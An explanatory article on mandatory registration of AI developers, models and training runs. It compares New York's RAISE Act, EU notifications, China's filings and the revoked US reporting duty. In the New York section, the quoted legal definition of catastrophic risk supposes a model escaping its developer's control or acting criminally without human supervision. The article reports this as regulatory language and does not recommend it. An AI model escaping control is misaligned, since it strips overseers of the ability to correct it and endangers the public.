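# Mandatory registration of AI models and training runs, and its effects on the registered

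## What registering a developer, a model or a training run means

AI registration is a legal duty on AI developers to tell a public authority about themselves, their models or their large computing jobs. New York State, the European Union and China each have some version of this duty in law, and academics and legislators have proposed stricter and looser ones. An AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A developer sets these numbers by passing huge amounts of text, images or other data through the model on thousands of specialised chips. One continuous computation of this kind is called a training run. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and most proposals concern these and the few companies that make them.

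Registration is an old and common practice. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, defines it as a formal requirement that a person, company, property or type of good be known to a government agency in order to take part legally in a jurisdiction. Her examples include land, surnames, cars, pesticides and share offerings. Its use is clearest with companies, where anyone who wants to sue a corporation can look up the agent who accepts legal papers on its behalf instead of tracking down the shareholders.

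### Registration, notification and licensing

Officials and commentators use these words loosely, so it helps to go by what each side has to do.

| Duty | What the developer does | What the authority may do in return |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Joins an official list, files set information and keeps it current | Penalise anyone who operates off the list; suspend an entry, if the law allows it |
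| Notification | Tells the authority that something exists or is planned, and carries on | Ask questions, apply further duties, penalise silence |
| Licensing | Applies for permission, shows that it meets a standard, and waits | Refuse, attach conditions, revoke |
| Public disclosure | Publishes information for customers, researchers and everyone else | Penalise false or missing statements |
| Statistical counting | Answers a questionnaire | Publish totals; ordinarily it may not use one respondent's answers against that respondent |

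*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a law essay from Stanford University by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, distinguishes disclosure, registration and licensing by purpose and burden. Disclosure informs the public, while registration informs the government. A licence permits something the law otherwise forbids, and an official normally has to review and deliberate before granting it.

The same essay concedes that the categories overlap in practice. American pesticide "registration" is in effect a licence, because approval requires a detailed weighing of costs and benefits. The rules for people who lobby in the United States for a foreign government combine registration with disclosure. These lobbyists must register with the Department of Justice within ten days of agreeing to do the work, and must also file copies of the material they distribute, which the public can read.

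A useful way to tell registration from licensing is to ask whether an official may reject a complete and truthful filing. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of state law, bars the largest developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current statement on file and have paid a required share of costs. Developers must file and pay but don't need approval, so by this test the law requires registration, although its ban on non-filers resembles a licence.

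A duty to notify the government can also grow into a duty to get its approval. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how companies could begin by giving the government advance notice of frontier training runs, later have to submit a risk assessment with the notice, and eventually may need approval for particular runs. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a scheme that requires approval from the start. The regulator approves a plan for safe and secure training, writes the requirements for release during training, and certifies the finished model only after the developer has produced evidence of compliance.

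*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a detailed proposal that Hadfield co-wrote, argues that the register should be kept separate from all this. It argues that safety tests for AI are too immature to support mandatory standards or licences, and it denies that a register is a first step towards stricter regulation. It also lists licensing, restricted access and mandatory off-switches among the measures that a register could later make possible. Both statements can be true, since a licensing office would need much the same information as a register collects.

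### What goes on the register

A register can list companies, models, training runs or the computing hardware, and each choice leaves something out.

Companies are easier to list than models or training runs because they are few, have addresses, and have someone who can sign for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. But a list of companies does not by itself show what they have built, and which companies are covered depends on how the law defines "large". New York and California set the threshold at $500 million in yearly revenue, so a company with modest sales falls outside the large-developer class even if its model is very powerful.

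Listing models comes closer to what people use. It also gives each system a fixed name, and Guha and colleagues point out that without one, regulators may struggle to tell whether two accident reports concern the same system. But models keep changing and gaining new versions. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI published in 2020, was a family of eight models whose sizes spanned three orders of magnitude, and McKernon and colleagues say at least fifty models could now be called GPT-3. They would let a developer register a family through its most capable members, with a full new entry once a version exceeds the previous best by about 20 per cent in size, computing, data or tested dangerous ability. Because this would give developers a reason to put every model in one family, the proposal would hold all members of a family to the strictest duties that apply to any of them.

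The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a single model more broadly. Under the guidelines, a model begins with its large pre-training run, the main run that gives it its general abilities, and it remains the same model through any later changes by the same developer.

Registering training runs gives the earliest notice of new models and covers models that developers never sell. But an entry for a planned run describes how much computing it will use and cannot describe what the finished model will do. Developers also often add abilities after the run by connecting the model to other software or finding better ways to instruct it.

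A register could also list chips and the clusters that house them, which are physical things with owners and power supplies. Guha and colleagues note that Microsoft's 2023 plan for AI regulation called for licences on the data centres that host large models as well as on the models. A register of clusters would miss developers who rent capacity, and knowing who owns the hardware does not show whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Hadfield would add AI agents, systems that carry out a general instruction by themselves and may sign contracts or buy goods to do so, because anyone harmed by an agent needs to find a person or company to sue.

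### Before training, after it, or at release

A developer knows a good deal about a big training run before it starts, because it has to set aside the chips. The European Commission relies on this when it says developers should estimate a model's total computing before pre-training begins. If the estimate passes the legal threshold, they have at most two weeks to notify the Commission. The weakness of filing this early is that there are no test results yet, and many experimental models are never released.

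Once training has ended, the developer can report measured quantities and test results. McKernon and colleagues would require registration after training but before public release, because the information is accurate by then and release greatly increases the number of people who could misuse the model. They acknowledge that harm can come sooner, through theft, a leak or loss of control during testing. Anderljung and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), likewise note that a deployment licence alone may be inadequate if someone can steal the model first, so they consider a separate licence for development. A duty that begins at release also does not cover models that a company uses only internally.

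McKernon and colleagues report that China's algorithm register allows providers to file even later, up to ten days after publication. Other industries offer no single precedent for when to register, since American drug developers register before clinical trials, pesticide makers before manufacture, and nuclear operators from the design phase.

### Working out training compute

Most of these laws and proposals decide who is covered by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of the kind computers perform on decimal numbers. For a common type of language model the Commission's guidelines give a short approximation:

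C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which developers split text. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how the parameter should change takes roughly four more. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, P must count only the active ones.

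Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

These figures roughly match Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta, for which McKernon and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 trillion training tokens. The resulting training compute is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 38 per cent of the American threshold of 10^26. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold with the same number of parameters.

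The guidelines also allow compute to be calculated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One worked example in the guidelines assumes a chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, running at half that speed. At that rate, 20,000 chips would take a little over six weeks to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

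The Commission accepts estimates from either method that are, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent. For the example this gives a range of about 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25, which keeps the model on the same side of both thresholds. But with an estimate of 9 × 10^24, the true figure could lie on either side of the European threshold.

Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to calculate. In this later stage of training, the model generates many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating attempts uses compute without changing any parameters, and the developer may discard most of the attempts. The formula has no term for this compute. The Commission's general rule counts all compute that contributes to a model's abilities. The guidelines explicitly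 include compute used to generate training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer has a model generate 100 such samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If the samples are of equal length, generating all 100 takes more than three times as much compute as training on the chosen ten. A developer who entered only the ten into the formula would report less than a quarter of the total compute.

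Other items stay out of the European count, among them safety tests, failed experiments and the training of the separate models that do the scoring. So does the compute behind a "parent" model in distillation, where a developer trains a new model to imitate a stronger one. A small model can therefore inherit much of a large one's ability while its own figure stays low. (Whether compute is a good guide to danger in the first place is a separate dispute.)

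Fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrower body of data, can add to a model's total training compute after release. A model that was under the threshold at launch can therefore cross it later, and the European Commission tells developers to keep tracking the total for as long as the model exists. When a different company does the fine-tuning, the law has to specify whose total the added compute counts toward. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a shorter explanatory page, states that only companies making significant modifications take on a provider's duties.

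### The design choices

Two registers with the same title can work very differently, depending on a handful of choices.

Who must register depends largely on the thresholds. McKernon and colleagues would include any model that passes 10^26 operations, 10^14 training tokens or 10^12 active parameters, and would lower the first threshold to 10^23 operations for models that specialise in dangerous fields such as biological sequences. A very broad rule would overwhelm the office with filings. Guha and colleagues counted over 120,000 models in 2023 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them.

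Registration can require little information or a lot. A developer notifying the EU mainly has to give its compute estimate, to two significant figures, and the method used to calculate it. Hadfield would also require the number of parameters, the nature and sources of the training data, the tests the developer has run and what it knows about the model's abilities and risks.

She wants only the government to be able to read the filings, as with tax returns. The EU similarly has developers submit documents through a confidential platform. The American register of clinical trials, by contrast, is public so that patients and doctors can learn from it.

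Checking a developer's claims takes more work than recording them. Guha and colleagues warn that some claims can be verified only through an in-depth audit, which the office may have neither the legal power nor the staff to carry out.

The usual penalty for failing to register is a fine, which McKernon and colleagues would set as a percentage of yearly turnover. They and Hadfield would also require customers to check that a model is registered. A business that bought access to an unregistered model would face a penalty, much as employers do when they fail to check that a recruit may legally work in the country. If the government suspended a registration, lawful commercial sales of the model would stop at once. The government would therefore have one of the main powers of a licensing authority, even though developers would not need its permission at the outset. Hadfield leaves open whether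 the duty to check should extend to a business that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, where there is no seller whose sales could be stopped.

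## The AI registers that exist, and the American reporting duty that ended

No register now in law goes as far as the one McKernon and colleagues proposed. New York will list companies, the European Union collects notices about models, and China keeps filings on services that the public can use. The United States federal government came closest to tracking training runs, through a reporting duty that President Biden created in October 2023 and President Trump revoked less than fifteen months later.

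### New York lists developers

New York's register is one section of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large frontier developers have until then to register through an online portal that the state opened on 10 November 2026. Infobae's examples of such developers are OpenAI and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

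A company must register if it meets a compute test and a revenue test. It must have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or have begun training one and intend to use that much. It and its affiliates must also have had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Because the revenue test counts the whole corporate group, a young laboratory with few sales meets it if a large company controls the laboratory. An independent laboratory whose sales first pass $500 million during 2027 would not have to register until 2028.

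The act covers any frontier model that someone develops, deploys or operates wholly or partly in New York, wherever the company has its headquarters. It exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and academic research at the state's accredited universities. "Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party, but the duty to register also covers developing and operating one, so a company that reserves its best model for its own staff must still file.

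The New York State Senate sets out the contents of the filing, called a disclosure statement, in section 1428 of the General Business Law. A developer must give:

- its identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its main office and of each office in New York;
- its largest owners;
- a main contact, who receives enquiries from government bodies, and two substitutes.

Under the ownership rule, a privately held developer must name everyone who beneficially owns 5 per cent or more of it, meaning the people or entities who really hold the stake, whatever name is on the paperwork. It must also name anyone who held that much in the previous five years. A listed company must name only owners of 50 per cent or more, and many listed companies have none. DIGIT, the state office that runs the register, will therefore learn a good deal about who finances a start-up but little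 about who owns a listed technology group.

The items specified in the statute cover only the developers' identities, owners and contact details. Developers need not provide any information about their models, such as names, estimated training compute or test results, or say where their data centres are. DIGIT could ask for more, because the section lets it prescribe the form and decide what information to require.

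A statement lasts two years, but the developer must renew it sooner if the information changes materially or the frontier model changes owner. The second trigger is a little odd because the register doesn't list models, so DIGIT could notice a missing renewal only if it learned of the model and its sale from another source.

Large frontier developers that register also pay the full cost of administering the act, which the Department of Financial Services divides among them in pro rata shares. Section 1428 does not specify whether the shares are equal or based on revenue or number of models. Few companies are likely to qualify, so each additional registrant should noticeably reduce the bill for the others. This gives registered companies some reason to want their competitors to register.

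A developer that fails to file, or leaves false information uncorrected, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, plus an amount equal to any unpaid costs. A full year of daily penalties would come to $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of yearly revenue for even the smallest company that has to register. The daily penalty applies to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines, although it defines both "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". Presumably the drafters meant a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer.

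The Attorney General can seek much larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. They apply if a large developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, does not report an incident, or departs from its own safety framework. The provision's wording could also cover a missing disclosure statement.

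The law also bans developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement. Section 1428 provides only money penalties for breaking this ban, on paper the strongest part of the register, and it is unclear how the state would stop a company from operating. The Paypers, a trade news site, reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against companies that fail to register would work. The Attorney General did announce a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

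DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed. The statute excludes their contact details from the list but does not settle whether their ownership details will appear.

### What New York learns outside the register

The state gets information about the models through other duties in the same act. Before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer must publish a transparency report on its website with the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

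The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escape the control of its developer or user.

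Every three months, a large developer must also send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of its frontier models. The act allows a different schedule if the developer proposes one and DIGIT agrees, and the National Law Review notes that the department's current guidance sets quarterly deadlines. These summaries may be more useful for oversight than the register, because they concern models the public has not seen. DIGIT must limit access to them, and they are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law, but it may share them with other public bodies. However, the summaries describe the developer's own assessments, whose quality depends on the methods the developer chose.

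Critical safety incidents have a shorter deadline. A developer must report one to DIGIT within 72 hours of determining that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. From 2028, DIGIT must produce a yearly report with anonymised information on the incidents it has reviewed.

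Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less must publish basic transparency reports and report incidents, but they do not register. This spares smaller companies some paperwork. It also leaves the state's contact list incomplete, so DIGIT could receive an urgent report from a company it has no file on.

Two other states have similar laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and much of the text of New York's law comes from it. It gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident and has no equivalent of section 1428. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the beginning of 2027 and adds independent compliance audits.

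### The European Union collects notices about models

The EU's AI Act requires a notification for each general-purpose model that passes 10^25 FLOP. This threshold is a tenth of New York's, and there is no revenue test. The duty falls on the provider, which is the company or other body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official online text of the provision, gives the provider at most two weeks to notify the Commission, counted from when the model passes the threshold or when it becomes known that it will.

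The notification period can therefore start before training does, because the European Commission expects providers to estimate compute at the planning stage. A provider whose first estimate is below the threshold must notify later if the model becomes reasonably likely to cross it. Article 52 does not require a provider to pause training while officials read the notice.

The duty applies to any company in the world that places a model on the EU market, and the guidelines define this broadly. The definition covers offering the model through a programming interface, download, cloud service or chatbot. It also covers using the model internally for a process that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A provider based outside the EU must first appoint a representative there.

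The Commission's guidelines also set an indicative limit above which a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself, at one third of the compute that went into the original. Llama 3.1 405B, the example from the previous section, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so another company would have to use more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in modifying it to become a provider. At the same number of parameters, that means training on more than 5.2 trillion further tokens. The modification alone would exceed the threshold for a new systemic-risk model. The modified model would keep the original's systemic-risk classification, and the modifying company would have to notify the Commission itself.

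If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original compute, the limit becomes a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. If Meta had kept its figures secret and others had no way to estimate them, a company modifying the model would reach the limit, and so come under the law, after roughly 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 5.2 trillion.

The Commission chose a relative limit because each token takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed figure would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. It concedes that few modifications may reach the limit at present. The limit is weaker when several companies modify a model one after another. If each measures its work against the model it starts from, three companies could each add 30 per cent and together more than double the total compute without any of them passing one third.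 But the limit is only indicative. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could still treat one of these companies as a provider.

### How a European provider can contest the label

A provider can argue in its notification that a model does not present systemic risk despite passing the threshold. The guidelines put the burden of proof on the provider, which should submit actual or forecast benchmark results, and preferably also the model's architecture, size, data and training methods. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision, and the provider has a right to respond and to see the file. The duties that come with systemic risk apply until the provider learns that the Commission has accepted its argument. The provider must notify the Commission again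 if the facts change substantially.

Providers will usually argue that their model is not among the most advanced. The AI Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The Commission treats this as a moving standard and will also consider how far the model exceeds the 10^25 threshold. As the leading models improve, it should therefore become easier for providers to get a model just over the threshold removed from the class, even if nobody raises the threshold. Safety measures do not help the provider's argument, because the Commission holds that a model with strong safeguards still presents systemic risk and that the safeguards are part of managing that risk.

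The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as part of the class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. A provider that had no duty to notify takes on the extra duties when it learns of the decision. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider should have notified it but did not, and in that case the duties apply from the moment the model qualified. A provider whose model was designated for its capabilities or impact can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal.

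These powers make the European procedure more than plain registration. An official can reject the provider's classification of a model. Rejection leads to more duties but does not prohibit the model.

The duty to notify began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it, including with fines, a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* puts the maximum fine for breaches such as inadequate safeguards at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million, several hundred times the total of a year of daily penalties in New York.

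Notifications to the AI Office are confidential, but Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, subject to trade secrets and intellectual property. The provision sets no deadline, and the Commission does not appear to have published the list. In late October 2026, its page for Article 52 linked to the guidelines but not to a list of models.

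The AI Office presumably keeps its own working list, since it asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions in its first information requests in August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But for now, researchers and customers can't check which models providers have notified to the Office, or notice if one is missing.

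### China files services that the public can use

China's system covers AI products offered to the public. Interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to assess and file services that could influence public opinion or mobilise the population, which in practice includes most public chatbots. The rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a company can train a very large model for its own research without filing it.

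The procedure depends on whose model the service uses. A company that offers a service on its own model completes a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, through its local office. A company whose app only calls a model that someone else has already filed completes a lighter registration with the local office. A travel company that builds an assistant on another firm's chatbot model would normally complete the lighter registration.

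National filing involves a security assessment that has little in common with New York's form. TC260-003, a technical document issued in February 2024, explained how providers should carry it out until a national standard replaced the document in November 2025. The 2024 document required a provider to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of safety risk. Reviewers had to draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers had to be acceptable. A second bank held at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with a minimum refusal rate of 95 per cent. A third was used to check that the model did not refuse too many harmless questions. The list of risks begins with content that conflicts with "core socialist values", including attacks on the state and the political system, and also covers privacy, discrimination and commercial violations.

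An application that truthfully reports failing scores would not meet those requirements. The test in the previous section was whether an official may reject a complete and truthful filing. By that test, China's national procedure is closer to a licence than its name suggests. The local registration of apps is closer to a true register, because the underlying model has already been assessed.

A provider must also tell users about its filing. CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November 2026, requires apps and features already on the market to show which filed or registered service they use, with the model's name and its filing or launch number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. Users can look up the number, and local officials can spot a missing one without opening an investigation. Neither New York nor the EU has an equivalent duty.

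The same notice updates the national totals. The August figures come from Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), a Chinese business news report on the previous notice.

| | National filings | Local registrations |
|---|---|---|
| Added in July and August 2026 | 124 | 133 |
| Total on 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| Added in September and October 2026 | 133 | 224 |
| Total on 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

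Registrations rose by 31 per cent in September and October, while filings rose by 12 per cent. If both kept adding as many per month as in that period, registrations would overtake filings in about May 2027. Most likely, more companies are now building products on existing models than are offering their own models to the public, though a stricter local office or a backlog of applications would produce the same pattern.

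These totals equal neither the number of models that Chinese developers have built nor the number of companies in the industry, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), a newspaper report from Paraguay, notes. One company may file several services. The September and October additions included three services that run directly on mobile phones and one that simulates human-like interaction. The count includes services of any size, because the filing requirement doesn't depend on training compute. Officials nevertheless announce the total, and cities such as Shanghai publish running additions of their own.

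A provider that breaks the interim rules faces penalties under China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. If those laws don't cover the violation, the authorities can issue a warning, order corrections within a set time, and suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Suspension probably matters more than a fine to a company whose business is the service.

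China also requires separate registration for technology that leaves the country. Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration in October 2026 for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. MiniMax described its registration as a technology-export registration with the Ministry of Commerce, covering some recent and forthcoming models. A week earlier, the government had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese model may therefore need registration with one authority for public use in China and with another for release abroad.

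### The American duty to report training runs

The federal duty in the United States applied earlier in a model's life than China's filing does, and it also covered hardware. It came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require information from industry for national defence. It instructed the Department of Commerce to obtain continuing reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, public health or safety.

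Companies had to report their current and planned training activities and how they protected those activities from attack. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights and what measures kept the weights secure. Weights are the trained parameters of a model, and anyone who has them can run it. Companies also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. None of these items appears in New York's disclosure statement.

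The order set provisional thresholds, until Commerce wrote its own, of 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A separate duty covered clusters of chips in a single data centre with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The chip in the Commission's worked example peaks at 989 trillion operations a second, so about 101,000 such chips would reach the cluster threshold. At half its peak speed, a cluster of that size would complete a 10^26-operation training run in a little over three weeks.

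In September 2024, after a pilot survey, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. It would have required any person or organisation in the United States to notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any acquisition or construction of a cluster above 10^20 operations a second, that was under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, to be answered within 30 days. After notifying the bureau, a company would have had to report for the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to pass the thresholds.

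Advance notice of a run contains little about the finished model, as the previous section explained. This design solved that problem, which New York's and the EU's designs leave open, by repeating its questions so that officials could have followed the same project from planning to testing. Officials could also have compared the cluster reports with the training reports. If a company owned 150,000 advanced chips and reported no large runs, they could have asked how the chips were being used. The cluster reports would not have covered foreign computing capacity rented by American developers, but the training run itself would still have been reportable.

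The public would have seen very little of what companies reported, because the Defense Production Act protects business information submitted in confidence unless the president or a delegate finds that withholding it would harm national defence. Wilful failure to report carried a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, so the criminal charge was the main deterrent.

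President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalized the proposed rule. Congress had never passed a statute specifically requiring the reports, so the president could remove the basis for the duty on his own. There seems to be no public evaluation of the reports from 2024, which leaves little evidence on whether they improved oversight.

In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome, and Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act eight days later, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress would have to pass a law that overrides it, or a court would have to strike it down. New York opened its portal in November 2026, and there is no sign that a federal register or an overriding federal law had come into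 force by then.

If a federal law, regulation or guidance document sets incident-reporting standards at least as strict as New York's, the RAISE Act allows DIGIT to let developers comply by reporting under the federal standards and sending the state a copy. The act offers no such substitute for joining the register.

### What each regime counts

The regimes use different units, so their totals cannot be compared. Suppose a large developer trains two models, each with more than 10^26 operations, and offers each through its own public chatbot in New York, the EU and China. The developer owns one cluster above the American threshold, and three other companies in China build apps that call its models. The last column of the table shows how many entries this would produce if every regime applied, including the American rule that Commerce never finalized.

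| Regime | What makes one entry | When it is due | Who can see it | Main penalty | Entries in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York register | A large frontier developer | By 1 January 2027 for existing developers; renewal every two years or after a material change | DIGIT; the public sees a list of filers | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid costs | 1 |
| EU notification | A model above 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of passing the threshold or knowing that it will | AI Office; a public list is required but does not appear to exist | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 2 |
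| China, national filing | A public service on the provider's own model | In practice, before public launch | The regulator; the public sees a list and a displayed number | Correction orders and suspension of the service | 2 |
| China, local registration | An app or feature that calls a filed model | In practice, before public launch | Local regulator; users see a displayed number | Correction orders and suspension of the service | 3, all from other companies |
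| US federal rule, proposed in 2024 | A training run above 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 operations a second | Every quarter, covering plans for the next six months | Department of Commerce, in confidence | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | 3: two runs and one cluster |

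## The case that registration is the groundwork of oversight

New York's register collects nothing about models, and the EU's notices contain little beyond an estimate of compute. The main academic proposals, starting with *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), would give governments much more information. Hadfield and her colleagues wrote that governments knew only what companies had chosen to disclose, and that companies could only guess which safety tests their competitors were running.

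At the time, Cuéllar headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the research institute that published the piece. O'Reilly runs a technology publisher. Hadfield, a law professor and economist, had been advising OpenAI since 2018. Her CV lists that role as ending in 2023 and includes a current part-time research post at Google (Hadfield 2026).

### A light duty, and what evasion reveals

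They proposed that each country keep a confidential national register of generative models slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities to a secure government office, but would keep the model and data files themselves. In the United States, the office could be in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. They thought existing laws on export controls and sensitive information might let the government start before Congress acted.

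Registration would be a light duty with heavy penalties for ignoring it. It would be illegal to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. Anyone who filed deceptive or inadequate information would at least lose their registration, and with it the right to sell the model.

Hadfield and colleagues expected nearly all compliance to come from people who mean no harm. They saw this as useful because a developer that avoids such a small duty marks itself out for closer scrutiny. Failure to file is a better warning sign when filing is easy. Suppose twenty developers are above the threshold and two of them have something to hide. If filing takes two days, perhaps one honest developer forgets, and two of the three non-filers deserve investigation. If it takes six months of legal work, perhaps six honest developers put it off, and only two of the eight non-filers deserve investigation.

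The argument has two weak points. Officials can notice a missing filing only if they already know the developer exists. And because registration requires little, a dishonest developer can easily file and leave out what it wants to hide. That would be a false statement to the government, which may be easier to prove in court than the harm itself, but someone would still have to discover the omission.

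### What developers would file

McKernon and colleagues developed the idea in detail in 2024. They give a register four purposes: to show officials what the leading models can do, to identify the models that a given rule covers, to supply evidence for new rules, and to build technical expertise inside government. To build that expertise, they would have civil servants run the register with little outsourcing. They cite as a warning the American aviation regulator, which let Boeing certify parts of its own aircraft.

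The filing would consist mostly of things a developer already knows.

| Subject | What the developer would file | What it could keep to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Legal identity, address, emergency contact | Board members, ownership and major clients, at least at first |
| Size | Total and active parameters, the total to within 10 per cent | Precise design of the network |
| Compute | All operations used in training and fine-tuning, to within 10 per cent | |
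| Training data | Number of tokens, to within 5 per cent, and broad types such as text or genetic data | Sources and copyright status |
| Hardware | Total computing capacity, and the name of any cloud provider | Locations of data centres |
| Security | Measures protecting the weights, training data and source code | |
| Testing | Methods and results of any tests it has run | Nothing, but no particular test is compulsory |
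| Use after release | What it monitors, and what would trigger a response | |

Developers would also state whether outsiders can download the weights, since nobody can recall a model once copies are circulating. They would confirm or correct the entry twice a year. McKernon and colleagues rejected quarterly reports, which the Department of Commerce had just proposed, because they thought these would add constant administrative pressure and little extra information.

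The tolerance for compute is 10 per cent, compared with the 30 per cent that the European Commission allows. McKernon and colleagues would compare the developer's figure with an independent assessment, but they don't say who would carry out that assessment.

### Why the supporters want it confidential

When Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly wrote, the EU's draft AI Act would have required developers to enter details of foundation models in a public database. They argued against this because companies need to protect some commercial details to keep innovating. They also objected to combining registration with other substantive duties, because they wanted a register that could stand alone. The final Act came closer to their position on secrecy, with confidential notifications and a public list of models, but it kept the other duties.

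McKernon and colleagues also give safety reasons for not publishing some registered information. The addresses of data centres, or the names of people with access to the weights, would help a thief or saboteur. Test results could show an attacker which model to misuse and how. Published technical details might also help competitors catch up and push everyone to release sooner.

They also give political reasons, saying that a confidential register would meet less resistance from AI companies, face less public scrutiny and take less time to set up. These are fair reasons to think the law would be easier to pass, but they are weaker as a guide to running the office, because outsiders would find it hard to tell whether officials were reading the filings at all.

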